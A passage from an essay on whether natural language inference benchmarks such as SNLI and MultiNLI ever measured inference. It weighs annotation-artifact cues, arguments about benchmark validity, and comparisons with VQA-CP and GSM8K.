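If a model can solve a share *s* of the items by inference, it scores *s* + 0.67(1 − *s*) when it follows the cue on the rest and *s* + 0.33(1 − *s*) when it guesses. To match a cue-following model with share *s*, a guessing model needs a share of about (1 + *s*)/2, which means closing half the gap between *s* and perfect inference. Selection therefore favours cue use when only some candidates use cues and inference is hard to improve.

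If all the candidates follow the cue whenever they cannot infer, their scores are 0.67 + 0.33*s*, and the highest scorer is also the best at inference. Every network trained on SNLI can learn its cues, which may be why the order of models was the same on the Hard pairs. The ranking can then be right even though the scores are misleading, as with Model C, which scores 84 percent but can infer only half of the answers.

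Following cues also helps a model less as it gets better at inference. The advantage is about 0.34(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of items the model can answer by inference. That is 17 points for a model that can answer half of the items this way and 3 points for one that can answer nine tenths.

Cues in the hypotheses alone cannot explain scores near 90 percent. Even if a model correctly answered all of the 67 percent of items with a helpful cue, it would need another 23 points from the remaining 33 percent, where the cue misleads, to reach 90 percent. It would therefore have to answer at least 70 percent of those remaining items correctly. With a stronger hypothesis-only classifier that scores 72 percent, the minimum is 64 percent. For MultiNLI, where fastText scored 54 percent, the minimum is 78 percent.

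These minimums follow from arithmetic alone, but they do not show that the additional correct answers come from inference. A model might also get them from word overlap or another cue that requires both sentences.

### The case that the benchmarks were invalid from creation

Raji and colleagues make the most general argument that the flaw was there from the start. They compare benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE, the suite that includes MultiNLI, to a museum in a children's book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold arbitrary collections, such as a room of carrots.

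Raji and colleagues argue that the selection of GLUE's tasks was similarly arbitrary. Its developers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems left enough room for improvement. The chosen tasks do not systematically cover the skills that understanding requires. For example, none tests pragmatics, or how context affects what a speaker means, and all are in English. GLUE also combines linguistic skill with knowledge of the world, which has no clear limits. Raji and colleagues conclude that a good score shows an ability to do well across the included tasks, not general language understanding.

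Raji and colleagues' argument does not depend on how researchers later used GLUE. But they mention annotation artifacts only in passing, and their argument would apply equally to a benchmark without any. They do not deny that such benchmarks are useful, and they recommend building tests for specific, well-defined tasks. One could accept their whole argument and still believe that MultiNLI measured inference between short English texts.

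The cues are relevant to the narrower claim that SNLI and MultiNLI did not measure even that. The minimums above are evidence against an extreme version of this claim, that hypothesis cues explain everything. So is the fact that RoBERTa's predictions usually fit the premises that Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote.

People also disagree about what the task is. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked 46 people who work on language technology to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently their field defines eight tasks. NLI came last, averaging 3.93 among the 30 who rated it, and machine translation came first with 5.26. Individual ratings for NLI ranged from 2 to 6. The survey was small and recorded only impressions, but it fits the long-running disagreement over labels. Bowman and Dahl give the toy example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich".

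Subramonian and colleagues argue that critics may judge a benchmark invalid because they understand the task differently from its developers, not because the developers made a mistake. For instance, objecting to the use of artifacts assumes a view about which methods of answering are acceptable. This is a reason to state that view openly, but it does little to excuse the artifacts, because on any ordinary definition of inference, whether it follows that the dogs are sitting on a couch depends on the premise.

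### The case that competition did the damage

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a better example of a benchmark that lost value over time. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But models have done substantially worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because their training data included the original questions or close copies. The early scores were therefore better evidence than the later ones. There is no comparable evidence that early scores on SNLI or MultiNLI were sound.

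VQA-CP, a benchmark for answering questions about images, is an example of developers fitting their methods to a test. It rearranges an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. If most training questions with a certain opening have the answer "yes", the answer in the test set is often "no". A model that ignores the image and relies on the usual answer from training should do badly, much as a model that relies on word overlap does badly on HANS.

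*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that almost all published methods for VQA-CP exploited knowledge of how the dataset was built. Researchers also tuned many of these methods on the test set, because the dataset had no validation set. The paper calls this a striking example of Goodhart's law.

To demonstrate the problem, Teney and colleagues wrote a program that looks only at the first few words of a question and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3 percent on yes-or-no questions, compared with 72.8 percent for the best published method they list, by Clark and colleagues. On questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number, it scored 0.02 percent.

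They also trained a standard model with a penalty for answering correctly when the question was paired with a random image, similar to the use of random premises in NLI. With a strong penalty, accuracy on the test set rose from 38.8 to 55.4 percent, which alone would suggest a large improvement. But accuracy on questions held out from the training set fell from 64.7 to 54.2 percent.

VQA-CP had a weakness from the start, because its test answers were roughly the reverse of its training answers, but this mattered only once developers designed or tuned methods around it. Networks trained on SNLI, by contrast, learned its cues in ordinary training, whether or not their developers knew about them. VQA-CP is more relevant to the challenge sets that researchers built in response to those cues. BERT's perfect score on HANS after training on its templates shows how easily developers could optimize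 for such a set too.

### The case that validity depends on the system tested

A high score on SNLI is good evidence of inference if it comes from a person who has never seen the labels, but weaker evidence if it comes from a classifier trained on half a million labelled pairs. On this view, a flaw can be in the data at release and do no harm until a system can exploit it.

The argument task fits this description well, because most systems in the original contest were too weak to benefit much from its cues. SWAG does too, because fastText could barely detect its cues but BERT could exploit them.

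SNLI fits this explanation less well. A system that could exploit its cues existed long before the dataset did, and later classifiers raised the hypothesis-only score from 63 percent to just 72 percent. The problem went unnoticed because researchers did not run the hypothesis-only test, even though their classifiers were strong enough to reveal it.

This view also predicts that models not trained on the labels will be better at inference than trained models with the same score. Liu, Kumar and colleagues found no such advantage in their comparison. This is evidence against the view, but it is not decisive, because their other datasets may contain similar cues, which would help the trained models.

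The same benchmark can also become more informative when systems are more capable. Higher MultiNLI scores were a better predictor of success on HANS for the better pretrained models than for weaker ones.

### The case for partial validity

Bowman and Dahl propose a standard that a benchmark can meet to a greater or lesser degree. If one system scores significantly higher than another, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They know of no simple way to test whether a benchmark meets this standard, but they list three minimum requirements:

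- The test data covers the full range of words and constructions in the relevant kind of text.
- It has a plausible way of testing every language skill that the task requires.
- It is sufficiently free of artifacts that no system can come close to human scores without those skills.

SNLI's hypothesis cues alone do not violate the last requirement, since 72 percent is well below the human figure of 88 or 89 percent. MultiNLI fails most clearly in coverage, because it has too few test pairs with complete word overlap but no entailment to reveal the errors BERT made on HANS. Removing the hypothesis cues would not have fixed this.

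MultiNLI was not unusually bad by these standards. Bowman and Dahl also ask for reliable labels, enough test examples and some means of discouraging social bias. They believe that no benchmark for a difficult and broad language task meets all of their criteria.

Their discussion of test size suggests another reason a benchmark might stop being useful. Going from 98 to 98.1 percent removes the same share of errors as going from 80 to 81 percent, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many test examples. A benchmark can therefore stop reliably ranking the best systems without any change in how they reach their answers. This could easily be mistaken for a Goodhart effect, because it also appears after years of rising scores.

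The claim that NLI benchmarks "never" measured inference covers every model and every kind of inference. Bowman warns against such broad negative conclusions, partly because studies of model failures tend to lag behind the newest systems. In a sample of ten 2021 conference papers analysing pretrained models, none studied a model released after summer 2019.

Researchers continued to cite Jia and Liang's 2017 results as if they described current systems, even after newer models scored higher. Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages, and the best system in their study had an F1 score of 39 on one version of the test. BERT-base later scored 64, and XLNet-base, a 2019 model, scored 69.

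Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The main HANS result is for a 2018 version of BERT trained on MultiNLI. That model is far weaker than current ones, and the HANS examples were designed to target suspected shortcuts.

This argument supports later models more than it supports the benchmark. Suppose a new model scores 90 percent on MultiNLI and also handles every construction in HANS. It can infer, but its MultiNLI score does not distinguish it from a model that handles those constructions badly, so its success does not make older MultiNLI scores good evidence of inference.

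The claim that a benchmark never measured inference is closest to true for the original argument task. BERT and the contest systems that Rodrigues and colleagues reproduced all fell to about chance once mirroring removed the cues in the warrants. The claim is too strong for SNLI and MultiNLI, because models kept much of their accuracy when the hypothesis cues were misleading, and the best ones also improved on the misleading HANS examples. It is more defensible to say that the scores overstated inference by an unknown amount and could not be used to identify particular failures.

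A benchmark's validity also depends on what people claim it measures. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a test of school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Similarly, MultiNLI scores can be fair evidence that one model labels ordinary sentence pairs better than another without being good evidence that either understands language.

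Benchmark developers often give no evidence that their benchmarks measure the intended ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from major conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
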